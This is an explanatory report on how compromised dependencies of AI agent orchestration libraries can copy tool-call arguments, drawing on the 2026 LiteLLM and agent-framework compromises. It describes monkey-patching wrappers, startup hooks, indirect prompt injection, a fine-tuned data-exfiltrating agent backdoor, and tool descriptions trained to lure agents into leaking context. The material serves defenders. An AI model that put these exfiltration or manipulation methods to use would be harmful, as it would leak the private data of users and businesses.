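# Theft of tool-call arguments through compromised dependencies of AI agent orchestration libraries

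## Tool calls, orchestration libraries and the packages beneath them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent by four abilities: it takes in input from its environment, keeps state between turns, plans towards a goal, and changes things outside itself through tools or messages to other agents. An agent uses a tool through a tool call, which is a structured request from the model that names the tool and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient and the text of a message. Other software then executes the request.

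An orchestration library sits between the model and the tools. It sends context to the model, parses the tool calls that come back, runs the tools and returns the results. The library depends on packages that other people publish, and those packages depend on others. If an attacker gets malicious code into one of them, that code can copy tool-call arguments to an outside server while every call still succeeds. Security engineers call such an unauthorised transfer exfiltration.

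### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot itself query a database or move money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." Other software has to carry out these actions, usually an orchestration library such as LangGraph, OpenAI Agents or CrewAI.

The example that follows is invented. An online shop runs a customer-support agent with a tool named `issue_refund`, which takes a customer number, a bank account, an amount and a free-text note. (The case is not exotic: OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for that company's models, lists refunds for lost orders among the things a tool might do.) A customer writes that a parcel never arrived, and after some back and forth the model produces this call:

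```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_number": "C-20481",
    "bank_account": "DE00 0000 0000 0000 0000 00",
    "amount": 129.50,
    "note": "Parcel lost. Customer is in hospital until the 14th and wants the money paid to her sister's account."
  }
}
```

The loop around that call runs like this:

1. The library sends the model its context, either directly or by way of an LLM router, a proxy that forwards requests to model providers. The context holds the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and a definition of each tool: its name, a description and a JSON schema that lists the arguments and their types.
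2. The model returns a tool name and the arguments as JSON text, with an identifier so that the result can find its way back to the right call.
3. The library parses the text into values the program can use, and checks them against the schema. An amount of "about a hundred" would fail here.
4. The library runs the tool. It passes the four values to the shop's own `issue_refund` function, which contacts the payment system. Some tools live in a separate program instead, such as an MCP server, which offers tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.
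5. The library adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends that back to the model, which either asks for another tool or writes its reply to the customer.

Developers can write this loop by hand in a few dozen lines, but many leave it to a library, which doesn't have to be a large framework. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* points developers to a "tool runner" in the company's client library that runs the tools and sends the results back automatically.

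The arguments pass through the agent's process more than once. In the loop Anthropic describes, each new request contains the original messages, the model's earlier response and the tool's result, so an account number in one call is sent again with later requests in the same conversation. Even when the provider runs a tool on its own servers, as Anthropic does with web search, the library receives a response that includes a record of what ran and what the tool returned. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that the application runs itself.

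OpenAI also offers a strict mode, which makes the model's arguments follow the schema reliably. It doesn't keep the arguments secret, and it may help a thief slightly, because every value arrives labeled with its parameter name.

### What the arguments contain

The model uses its runtime context to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call and what arguments to pass. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang et al., 2026) describes this context as a mixture of material from the current task and material that persists across tasks. The current task's material includes the user's prompt, the conversation and the agent's intermediate steps. The persistent material may include a memory of the user's preferences, records from a knowledge base and the list of installed tools.

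The model therefore selects a tool call's arguments from the information available to it, often combining several sources. In the refund example, the amount might come from an order database and the customer number from the support ticket, while the customer typed her sister's account number into the chat. The note is probably the most sensitive field. The schema requires only that it be text, and the model includes whatever seems useful to the person who will read it. Here that includes a hospital stay, which the shop's database was not designed to record.

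Stored credentials are a different kind of target. Passwords, API keys and cloud tokens sit in files and environment variables before the agent starts, and malware can look for them in well-known places. Their owner can also revoke them. Tool-call arguments do not exist until the model writes them, they concern one task, and after a leak there is often nothing to revoke: a customer can change her bank account with some trouble, but not the fact that she was in hospital. On the other hand a stolen database password may open every customer's record at once, whereas arguments leak one call at a time. An attacker would not always prefer the arguments. They matter most where no single stored secret gives access to the same combination of facts, or where the agent handles a steady stream of valuable calls. (The two categories overlap when a tool takes a password or token as an argument, which some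 do.)

OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already has. If the program has the order number, for example, OpenAI suggests giving the model a `submit_refund` tool with no parameters and having the code supply the number. This reduces the model's work and removes a chance of error. It gives only limited protection against a malicious package, because the order number still passes through the process in which the package runs on its way to the refund function.

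### Packages and what they bring with them

A package is a bundle of code that its author publishes under a name and a version number. Developers install packages from a registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. A package that a program needs is called a dependency of that program. Dependencies can have their own dependencies, called transitive dependencies, which the installer also fetches. PyPI (2026) describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them", though its staff and outside researchers try to find and remove malicious packages.

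LangChain, a widely used agent framework, shows how quickly the list grows. Version 1.2.15 of the `langchain` package, which LangChain (2026) released on 3 April, requires three others: `langchain-core`, `langgraph` and `pydantic`. Version 1.4.0 of `langchain-core`, which LangChain (2026) released on 11 May, requires nine, and one of those is `langsmith`, the client for the company's monitoring platform. A build of `langsmith` that Anaconda (2026), a distributor of Python software, uploaded two days later requires nine more, including `requests-toolbelt`, a set of helpers for web requests, and `zstandard`, which compresses data. One path through the tree therefore reads:

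`langchain` → `langchain-core` → `langsmith` → `requests-toolbelt`

The developer of the refund agent requested only the first of these packages, and the other three came with it. `langsmith` is a required dependency, so it is installed even if the shop never uses the monitoring platform.

Package authors also often accept a range of versions for each dependency, so that the installer can find one set that suits every package. `langchain` 1.2.15 accepts any `langchain-core` from 1.2.10 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. Between 3 April and 11 May, LangChain published ten further versions of `langchain-core` in this range, not counting previews. A team that had fixed only `langchain`, at 1.2.15, could have picked up any of the ten at its next installation without changing its own code. The limits are weaker further down the dependency tree. `langsmith` sets a minimum version but no maximum for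 six of the nine packages it requires, so it will accept any newer version of those six, whether published by the maintainers or by someone with their passwords.

By November 2026 the newest release of `langchain-core` was 1.8.4, according to *langchain-core* (2026), a page on the download counter pepy.tech. The page also recorded about 158 million downloads of the package in 30 days, but that figure includes automated builds and is a poor measure of the number of users. The most popular release over the preceding quarter accounted for only 4.1% of downloads, so two companies that both use LangChain may well be running different code.

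*ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 Python agent frameworks and counted 1,223 dependency specifications, about 24 per framework. Of these specifications, 35.0% named an exact version and 25.5% set no version limit. Many of the frameworks depend on the same few packages. Of the 51, 38 require `pydantic`, which many Python programs use to check structured data, including tool arguments; 24 require `openai` and 23 require `requests`. Huang and colleagues worry mainly about breakage, since a careless change to `pydantic` would reach three quarters of the frameworks. A malicious change would reach just as many, although a package that popular also has many people looking at it.

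In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) studied 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the packages beneath them add another 309 million, so an operator who chooses these projects also takes on nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of project code.

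The number of packages in one agent lies between these two counts. The figure of 11,508 is far too high because the 48 projects include training and infrastructure software that would never share a process with a refund tool. The figure of roughly 24 specifications per framework is too low because it covers only the packages each framework declares, not the further packages those depend on. A team can get its own number in a few minutes by installing its framework in an empty environment and listing the installed packages.

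### What the attacker controls

*AgentFlow* (2026), a paper on analysing agent programs, describes them as "built on ordinary host-language code". Ordinary Python does not isolate packages from one another. Once a package loads, it runs in the agent's process and shares its memory and permissions. This is true at any depth in the dependency tree, so a compression library has the same access to files and the network as a function that pays refunds.

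The attacker controls one package in the agent's process, typically through a malicious release, which is a published version containing code meant to harm its users. The attacker does not control the model, the prompt or the tools. The model chooses the right tool and fills in the right arguments, and the shop's own function pays the customer's refund, but the compromised package also sends a copy of the four values to the attacker. The package could also tamper with the call, for instance by swapping the bank account number, but the unpaid customer would then complain. Copying the values is harder to notice because the customer still receives the refund.

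Prompt injection and backdoored models can expose similar data, but both work by influencing what the model does. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the model acts on them. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) presents an attack that fine-tunes the model to fetch a user's stored details and send them out disguised as a search request. A malicious package does not change the model's behaviour. FutureSearch's account of the March 2026 compromise of the LiteLLM library, *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor*, therefore summarises the attack as "no tricking of LLMs required".

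A malicious tool is easy to confuse with a malicious package. Jia and colleagues give three conditions for such a tool to steal an agent's context: the agent must select the tool, the agent must pass the context to it as arguments, and the tool's code must send those arguments to the attacker. Most of their paper concerns the second condition, because a tool normally receives only what the model passes to it. A package inside the agent's process doesn't need the first two conditions. It may be able to read the arguments of every tool the agent calls, including tools that the shop wrote itself and trusts completely.

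A filter that scans prompts for hidden instructions, or a monitor that checks whether the model's tool calls make sense, will not detect theft by a compromised dependency, because the prompts and tool calls are normal. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Chu defines the layers as having separate trust boundaries, and real software is usually less cleanly divided, but the argument fits this case well because the supply chain and the model's reasoning are in different layers.

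Yang and colleagues draw a related distinction between the static supply chain of traditional software, where developers finalize the libraries before deployment, and the documents and tools that an agent picks up as it runs. Malicious dependencies belong mostly on the static side, but the distinction is not firm. Their survey notes that agents routinely install packages in the middle of a task, and that common package managers let a package run code during installation, before the agent has called the tool it needs.

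## How a malicious release gets into an agent stack

In the refund example, the shop's installer requested a package from PyPI by name and version range and unpacked whatever release it received, so the shop got a harmful package without choosing one. To reach the shop's agent this way, an attacker must get a malicious release onto PyPI under a name that the shop or one of its dependencies already requests.

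### Routes into the registry

A registry accepts uploads from anyone who presents a valid publishing token, a long password that maintainers create so that a script can publish releases without a person present. A thief with the token can upload a file from any computer, and the project's public source code stays clean. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, found this in May 2026 at `durabletask`, a Python package from Microsoft. The attacker bypassed the repository's build process and used a stolen token to upload three malicious versions within 35 minutes. (In June someone used a contributor account that attackers had already compromised to plant configuration files in the source repository itself. Those ran a credential stealer when a developer opened the repository in a coding tool such as Claude Code or Cursor.)

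Other attackers take over the build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into a package and publishes it. They can change what goes into the package, which the project's own pipeline then signs and uploads. Pipelines often hold publishing tokens too, and attackers may simply steal one of those instead.

An attacker can publish a lookalike package without breaking into anything. They register a name that resembles a real one, perhaps with a letter missing or a plausible ending such as `-tools`, and wait for someone to type it or copy it from bad instructions. Agents that install packages during a task can also make this mistake, because a model can generate a plausible but wrong package name. A lookalike reaches only the people and agents that get the name wrong, whereas a malicious release of a popular package reaches people who install the correct package as usual.

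A package's legitimate maintainer can release a harmful update. The maintainer of `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that lets agents send email, did this in 2025. There is no stolen token to revoke, and checking who published the release does not reveal the problem.

### From a bad upload to an automatic installation

A malicious release does nothing while it sits in the registry. Some installer has to select it, and a loose version range lets that happen without anyone deciding to upgrade. Suppose the shop's agent uses a framework that requires `litellm>=1.80`, which means version 1.80 or anything newer:

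1. An attacker uploads version 1.82.8, a higher number than the latest genuine release.
2. The shop's build server starts a routine rebuild of the refund agent and asks PyPI which versions exist.
3. The installer discards the versions outside the range and, as installers normally do, picks the newest of the rest.
4. The server packs 1.82.8 into the new image, and the malicious code runs when the agent next starts.

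Nobody at the shop edited a file. The same thing can happen on a new employee's laptop, in an automated test, or in a tool that builds a fresh environment every time it launches. If the shop had recorded an exact version for every package in the dependency tree, the installer would have fetched the old release again.

Like a version range, a Git tag or Docker image tag can refer to different code over time. A Git tag marks a particular state of a project's source code, but someone with enough access can move it. A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and its tags, such as `latest`, can be moved in the same way. Attackers used all three kinds of label in the two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026.

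### The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many providers through one interface. Its maintainers also offer a proxy server, which is an LLM router.

The attack began five days earlier with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known vulnerabilities. According to Datadog Security Labs, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 on 19 March. They also redirected 76 of the 77 tags of `trivy-action`, the add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service, so projects that kept using the same tag now got malicious code. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* gives the count as 75 of 76 tags.

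Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes what the attackers did next. On 23 March they used the same infrastructure to attack KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. On 24 March LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, and the malicious scanner stole LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token. Snyk places the theft in GitHub's build service, while Boost points to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI, a competing service. The official Python advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also traces the stolen token to Trivy. The attackers got in through an unpinned tool that LiteLLM used to check its software, so a review of the packages LiteLLM itself requires would not have found the weakness.

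The attackers used the token to upload version 1.82.7 and, thirteen minutes later, 1.82.8. According to HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), both versions carried malicious code in the file that implements the proxy server, and the code ran when a program imported that module. (OSV describes the trigger more broadly, as an import of any module in the package.) Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup hook named `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts. These files normally list where to look for packages, but they can also contain code that Python executes. The malware in 1.82.8 therefore ran every time Python started in that environment, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM.

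Malicious code in a startup hook can reach far more systems than code that runs only on import, because the package only has to be installed. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of `mistralai`, the Python client for Mistral's models, whose code ran only on import. LiteLLM was not affected, because it contacts Mistral directly over the web and never imports the client.

Once running, the March malware searched files and environment variables for SSH keys, Git and Docker credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database settings, shell histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also requested access tokens from cloud metadata servers, which issue credentials to programs running on cloud machines, and tried to read the secrets stored in AWS Secrets Manager. It sent all this to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's own. To stay on the machine, it set up a background service called "System Telemetry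 Service". On Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, it also started a new pod. According to OSV, this second stage contacted another domain for further instructions.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the theft. OSV credits the report to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch. A plugin had automatically installed LiteLLM on his machine, according to *anatomy of a supply chain attack litellm on pypi*, a post on a personal blog. The machine ran out of memory and froze, and he traced the problem to the new package. Snyk attributes the crash to an accidental fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself. The startup hook ran whenever Python started, and it launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process also ran the hook and launched a third, and so on. The attackers presumably added the hook to reach more machines. Version 1.82.7 had no hook and might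 have gone unnoticed for longer.

Published figures for the exposure window range from 40 minutes in *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), to five and a half hours in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, an analysis by the security vendor Xygeni. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) has timestamped updates from the day of the attack.

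| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Attackers upload 1.82.7 | Dholakia and Jaff |
| 10:52 | Attackers upload 1.82.8 | Xygeni |
| About 11:20 to 11:30 | PyPI quarantines the releases, after "about 40 minutes" | Dholakia and Jaff |
| 12:30 | FutureSearch extends its warning to 1.82.7 | FutureSearch |
| 13:03 | FutureSearch reports that the project owner's account has closed the public GitHub issue, which hundreds of bots are spamming | FutureSearch |
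| About 13:38 | PyPI quarantines the releases, on a conflicting account | Snyk |
| By 16:00 | PyPI and the maintainers delete both versions | Dholakia and Jaff |

The reported times differ mostly because the sources count different periods. A quarantine stops installers from fetching a package while staff investigate, so the maintainers' 40 minutes measures how long a new installation from PyPI could pick up the malware. Xygeni counts up to the deletion, which adds several hours when the releases were already blocked. Snyk's time fits neither period (it may be when the quarantine became widely known), and the maintainers are the better authority because they dealt with PyPI directly. A team that wants to know whether it was hit should check the versions on its machines and in its saved images rather than rely on these times, since Xygeni found that copies of the deleted files remained on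 PyPI's delivery network.

The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official Docker image. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image's dependencies were pinned to exact versions. In August, the security firm Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Markovic's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Investigators attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

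### LiteLLM again, on 21 October

After March the company built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks. Seven months later that pipeline published a malicious release. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the break-in to 27 May, when a configuration file went into one of the company's public repositories. The file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's agent platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. The team quickly noticed, overwrote the file and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

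On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token. The agents used this token to propose changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no limits on its use. The attacker could write to every repository, and ran build jobs that copied out more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

Next, the attacker tried to make the release process fetch its package from a malicious repository. The attacker first proposed this as an ordinary change and failed to get the approvals, then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions. A release normally also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. That same week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to get fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token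 and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

LiteLLM later said that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. A valid signature on this release correctly showed that the pipeline had produced it, but the release's contents did not match the public source. In *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, Singh (2026) found one extra line in the build settings that added a folder to the package. The folder held a credential stealer and a backdoor, and startup hooks ran both every time Python started. Among other things, the stealer took the model providers' keys from the database of a LiteLLM proxy. The backdoor repeated the theft every hour and could download and run new code.

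The release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. This time the Docker images were also malicious, until 14:20, and Markovic lists `latest` and `main-stable` among the tags that delivered them. A company that pulled the stable image during that time got the malware without specifying version 1.107.0. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, counted about 49,000 downloads. A download does not necessarily mean a compromise, but within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was already trying out stolen AWS logins.

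### The agent-framework compromise of 17 November 2026

The PyPI package for Microsoft Agent Framework, an orchestration library, is `agent-framework`, which gets about 41,000 downloads a week. At 20:35 UTC on 17 November, an attacker uploaded a malicious version, 1.26.1. Version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later, and by about 21:30 neither was available. If downloads were spread evenly over the week, the package would have had slightly more than 200 in those 55 minutes.

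The fullest account is *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for Wiz from the same day. Microsoft's source repository had no tag or release for version 1.26.1, and the malicious code did not appear on its main branch. Microsoft also normally publishes each version as both a wheel (a ready-to-install file) and a source archive, together with a core package of the same number. Version 1.26.1 came only as a wheel and still required the core package of 1.26.0.

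Read concludes that someone may have built the file outside the normal process and uploaded it directly to PyPI. That would be consistent with a stolen token, as in the `durabletask` incident, but as of 17 November, Read had not confirmed the cause or found a link between the two incidents.

Both versions relied on startup hooks, so here too the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program imported the framework. The attacker disguised the malware as telemetry, the usage and error reporting that many libraries send to their makers. The stealer in 1.26.1 was in a file called `_telemetry.py`, was described as a "Lightweight runtime diagnostics hook", and sent web requests under the name `af-runtime-diagnostics/1`. An administrator who saw one of these names in a file listing or network log could easily have ignored it. The second version used a different hook and restored the module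 that the first had altered, and Read warns that searching only for the file names from 1.26.1 will miss the second version.

The stealer mainly targeted Microsoft's cloud. It took environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN, SECRET or OPENAI, looked for similar values in the environments of up to 300 other processes, and copied up to 60 credential files. It also requested access tokens from Azure's identity service for a dozen kinds of resource, including storage, search and the vault that holds other secrets. Version 1.26.2 raised the limit to 80 files and also targeted GitHub's build service, where it could request identity tokens that can be exchanged for access to Azure. A company that stored no passwords in its build system was therefore still exposed if Azure was set to accept that system's identity tokens.

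The malicious release sent all of this in a single request to webhook.site, a public service where developers inspect web traffic. The attacker used the free tier, which limits each address to 100 requests and seven days. Read confirmed that the address captured no more than 50 requests. Since that is below the cap, the quick removal from PyPI probably limited the damage more than the service's limits did. The number of victims may differ from the number of requests, since one machine may have sent several requests and one request may have held working credentials for a company's whole cloud account.

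### Credentials, not arguments

In all three attacks, the malicious code was where it could have read tool-call arguments. In March it was in LiteLLM's proxy module, which handles agents' requests in plaintext, and in November it came with a library that itself runs the tools. But OSV, Singh and Read describe the theft of credentials, which the malware took from files, environment variables, a database of provider keys and cloud platforms' identity services.

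This is partly because a startup hook runs before the agent has made any tool calls, so code that takes a single snapshot then finds stored secrets but no arguments. The November stealer worked this way. It split off into a separate process where the operating system allowed it, sent one request and did not retry if the request failed. To collect arguments, code has to still be running in the agent's process when the agent makes tool calls.

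The March version of the LiteLLM malware contacted a server for further instructions, and the October backdoor could run whatever its operator supplied, so the attackers may have taken more from a given machine than the original code collected.

Credentials also suited the attackers' apparent motive. Wang reports that the October attacker searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for tokens to model providers' services. Martin reports that the attacker used the stolen AWS logins to test which AI models each account could use. Wiz recognised this as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services on stolen accounts and leave the owners with the bill. Such criminals can use a provider key within hours and have little reason to wait for a refund note. An attacker interested in a particular company or its customers might choose differently.

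Even a thief who wants only credentials may have reason to read an agent's traffic. Markovic describes cases LiteLLM has seen in which the coding agent Claude Code put a user's GitHub token in the body of a response. The company at first believed that the October attacker had taken the GitHub tokens from logs of such responses. Wang's later analysis replaced that explanation, but tokens can still appear in those logs.

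## How code inside the agent's process can copy arguments and send them out

An attack in June 2026 on Mastra, an agent framework that developers install from npm, shows what malicious code can collect from outside the agent's process. Microsoft (2026) reports that the attackers took over a maintainer's account and published new versions of more than 140 Mastra packages. The new versions required an extra package called `easy-day-js`, an imitation of a popular date library. npm ran that package's script during installation, and the script downloaded another program and started it as a hidden process. The program collected browser histories, an inventory of cryptocurrency wallets and details of the machine, but Microsoft describes no theft of tool calls. The program ran beside the agent and did not share its memory. (It did keep asking the attackers' server for new tasks, so they could have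 sent it other code later.)

### Shared memory and shared permissions

The operating system gives each process its own memory and normally stops other processes from reading it, but it doesn't isolate pieces of code within the same process from each other. When the refund agent starts, Python loads the orchestration library, the payment code and the packages they depend on into one process. The text of the refund note later becomes an object in the memory they share. Python also keeps a single list of loaded modules, which code in any module can use to find the others.

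Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, works in much the same way. Its maintainers warn in their security guidelines that "any package can access powerful resources such as network access". They don't consider this a flaw because Node.js treats all the code it runs as trusted, including dependencies. *NodeShield* (Cornelissen and Balliu, 2025) cites research in which the average npm package relied on 79 others, from 40 maintainers. All of those packages would have the full permissions of an application that loaded them.

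Cornelissen and Balliu give the example of `rate-map`, a package that converts a number between 0 and 1 to another range and needs no access to files or the network. An attacker published a version that also found and rewrote the code of a second package, `dl-tar`, apparently to break the installer for the programming language PureScript. Node.js did not prevent this, even though `rate-map` had never listed `dl-tar` as a dependency.

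Operating-system permissions do not separate packages that run in the same process. *Threadbox* (2025), a paper on sandboxing parts of a program, describes this problem in a web application. If the sandbox covers a whole process, every part of the application gets the combined permissions of all the parts, unless developers split the work among several processes.

A package can also act before the application calls any of its functions, because the code at the top level of a Python module runs as soon as a program imports it. Chen and Li (2026), in *Python Import as an Execution Boundary*, point out that this code can read files, use the network or change settings for the whole process. One of their examples is a single assignment that turns off TLS verification, the check that a program is talking to the genuine server. They studied faults in legitimate software and excluded malware, but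 malicious code can use the same mechanism.

By the time the shop's agent answers its first customer, every package it has imported has had a chance to alter the functions around it. A startup hook runs even before the orchestration library loads.

### Wrapping a function

Python and JavaScript let code in a running program replace a function defined elsewhere in the same process by assigning a new function to its name. Programmers call this monkey patching, and much legitimate software relies on it.

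OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting measurements from running programs, is a good example. It has an agent (an add-on, with no language model in it) that operators can attach to any Python application. According to OpenTelemetry's *Python zero-code instrumentation*, the add-on works mainly by monkey patching, so the operator gets timings and error reports without editing the application. OpenTelemetry's *Demystifying Automatic Instrumentation* explains the technique in general terms. Applied to the refund agent, it would go like this:

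1. As the agent starts, the monitoring package finds the library's function for running tools and keeps a reference to it.
2. The package puts a function of its own, called a wrapper, under the original name.
3. The model asks for `issue_refund`. The orchestration library calls the usual function name, which now leads to the wrapper, and hands over the customer number, bank account, amount and note.
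4. The wrapper notes the time and calls the original function with the same values.
5. The original function runs the tool and returns the result. The wrapper notes the time again, records how long the call took and passes the result back unchanged.

The wrapper leaves the library's source files unchanged and returns the result the orchestration library expects. It doesn't need to read the arguments to measure a duration, but it must receive them to pass them on. OpenTelemetry's teaching example prints the function's first argument next to the duration. A malicious wrapper would follow the same five steps and also keep a copy of the arguments.

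*Monkey-Patched PyPI Packages Use Transitive Dependencies to Steal Solana Private Keys* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a real theft of this kind. Solana is a cryptocurrency network, and anyone who holds the private key to a wallet can spend the funds in it. A package called `semantic-types` wrapped the functions that another library uses to create keys. The wrapper called the original function, returned a valid key, and gave a copy to a background task that encrypted it and sent it out, so the caller didn't have to wait for the transmission. Five other packages from the same publisher required `semantic-types`, so a developer who installed one of them received it as a transitive dependency.

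The publisher released a harmless `semantic-types` in December 2024 and added the malicious code five weeks later. By the time of Boychenko's analysis, the six packages had more than 25,900 downloads in total. This wrapper took only a function's result, but a wrapper also receives the function's inputs, so the same method would work on a tool call's arguments.

Wrapping has the same practical limits for thieves as for monitoring companies. OpenTelemetry notes that a wrapper may miss functions that the program called before the wrapper was in place, and that it can stop working when developers change the underlying code. LangChain's users run many different releases, so a wrapper around one of its internal functions would probably fail on many machines. Public functions that change rarely are more reliable targets. The method also depends on the programming language. Java monitoring tools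 rewrite compiled code as it loads, and Go tools add their code while the developer builds the program. A malicious Go package still ends up in the agent's process, but it cannot replace functions as easily as a Python package can.

### Where the refund call is readable

TLS encrypts the refund call between the model provider and the shop's server. Software on the server has to decrypt the call before anything can act on it, and the arguments are then readable at several points.

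The first package to handle the call is the model client, which exchanges messages with the provider. It sends the full context and receives the new call, sometimes in fragments that it has to join. The client usually leaves the web traffic to a more general package such as `requests`. Code in such a package may be able to read both the agent's messages to the model and the shop's instructions to its payment system.

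Next the library parses the arguments and checks them against the schema, often with `pydantic`. The data is then in its most convenient form, with each value converted to the right type and stored under its own name. The validation code doesn't need the rest of the conversation and normally doesn't receive it.

Many orchestration libraries also offer callbacks, which are functions that a developer registers and the library calls at set moments, such as just before and after a tool runs. Developers use them for logging, cost tracking and approval steps. A guide from the publisher Packt describes event hooks like these and monkey patching as two ways to monitor a Python library. A malicious package that registers a callback doesn't need to replace any code, because the library passes the arguments to it.

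Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI have a related feature called lifecycle hooks, which are configuration entries that tell the agent software to run a shell command when an event such as a tool call occurs. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an update adds malicious hooks to a harmless plugin. Of 1,000 test runs on seven such agents, 77% produced the full intended effect. The model blocked none of them, because the agent software runs the command without involving it. Unlike a callback, the command runs in a separate process. It has the user's permissions but can't read the agent's memory, so it can get arguments only from the agent software or from files.

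After the checks, the tool dispatcher looks up the function for `issue_refund`, calls it with the final arguments, and receives the result. The dispatcher handles every tool that the library runs, but not those that run on the provider's servers.

In the example, `issue_refund` is the shop's own function, so the dispatcher calls it directly. If the shop had put the tool in an MCP server, the dispatcher would pass the call to an MCP client, which would put the tool's name and arguments into a message and send it to the server. Either way, the function or server receives the four values and uses the shop's payment credentials to send the money.

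| Where the code runs | What it can normally read | Which calls |
|---|---|---|
| Model client | Instructions, conversation, tool definitions, earlier results and the new call | All tools, including those the provider runs |
| Response parser | Tool name and arguments, first as text and then as values | All tools named in the responses it parses |
| Schema validation | Arguments by name, converted to the right types | All tools whose arguments it checks |
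| Callbacks and hooks | Whatever the software passes to them, often the tool's name, arguments and result | Usually all tools, unless the developer registers them for one |
| Tool dispatcher | Final arguments and result | All tools that the library runs |
| MCP client | Arguments and results in messages to and from MCP servers | All tools on the servers it connects to |
| The tool itself | Its own arguments, its result and the credentials it uses | One tool |

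The table lists what reaches each point in normal operation, but a malicious package can also act at other points. A package meant only to validate data can wrap the model client, and a package that tool calls don't normally pass through can wrap the dispatcher. A defender can still use the table to decide where to look first, because a package already on the path can read arguments without altering any other package, which leaves less for a reviewer to notice.

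Legitimate monitoring tools attach at several of the same places, so a wrapper that a team finds around its dispatcher may be the team's own monitoring software. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for naming what an agent does, has separate labels for model requests, agent runs and tool executions. It lists LangChain and CrewAI agents as examples of agents that run in the same process as the program that calls them.

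### A malicious tool compared with a malicious library

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a study of tools that carry malicious code, states that a tool typically cannot read the user's prompt or the agent's earlier tool calls and their responses "unless such information is explicitly passed as input arguments". The tool does inherit the agent's other privileges, such as access to the file system, where the agent's memory, knowledge base and credentials are often stored.

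Suppose the shop installs a malicious parcel-tracking tool from a public directory. The model would send it the lost parcel's tracking number, but not the bank account or the note about the hospital, which aren't needed to track a parcel. A malicious compression package deep in the dependency tree, which isn't one of the model's tools, could wrap the dispatcher and copy the tracking number, the bank account, the note and the payment system's reply. It could also copy the whole conversation by wrapping the model client.

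| | Malicious tool | Malicious library in the agent's process |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Those the model sends to this tool | Those of every tool the agent calls |
| Prompt and conversation | Only if the model includes them in the arguments | Yes |
| Results of other tools | Only if the model includes them in the arguments | Yes |
| Files and stored credentials | Those within the agent's permissions | Those within the agent's permissions |
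| Must the model select it? | Yes | No |

The tool sees only what the model decides to pass to it, but an attacker can influence that decision. Jia and colleagues built an attack that does this through the tool's description. They trained a language model to write descriptions that present extra context as necessary for a correct result, and rewarded it when a test agent both chose the tool and passed the context along. The method extracted user prompts, conversation histories and lists of installed tools. It still worked when the victim's agent used a different model from the one used in training. Scanners that check descriptions for hidden instructions did not reliably stop it, because these descriptions contain no overt instruction.

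A malicious tool may obtain much of what a malicious library can copy, but only if the model writes that material into the call. Anyone who reads the arguments would find it odd that a parcel tracker receives an entire customer conversation. A malicious library leaves no such sign in the arguments, because it can copy them from an ordinary call.

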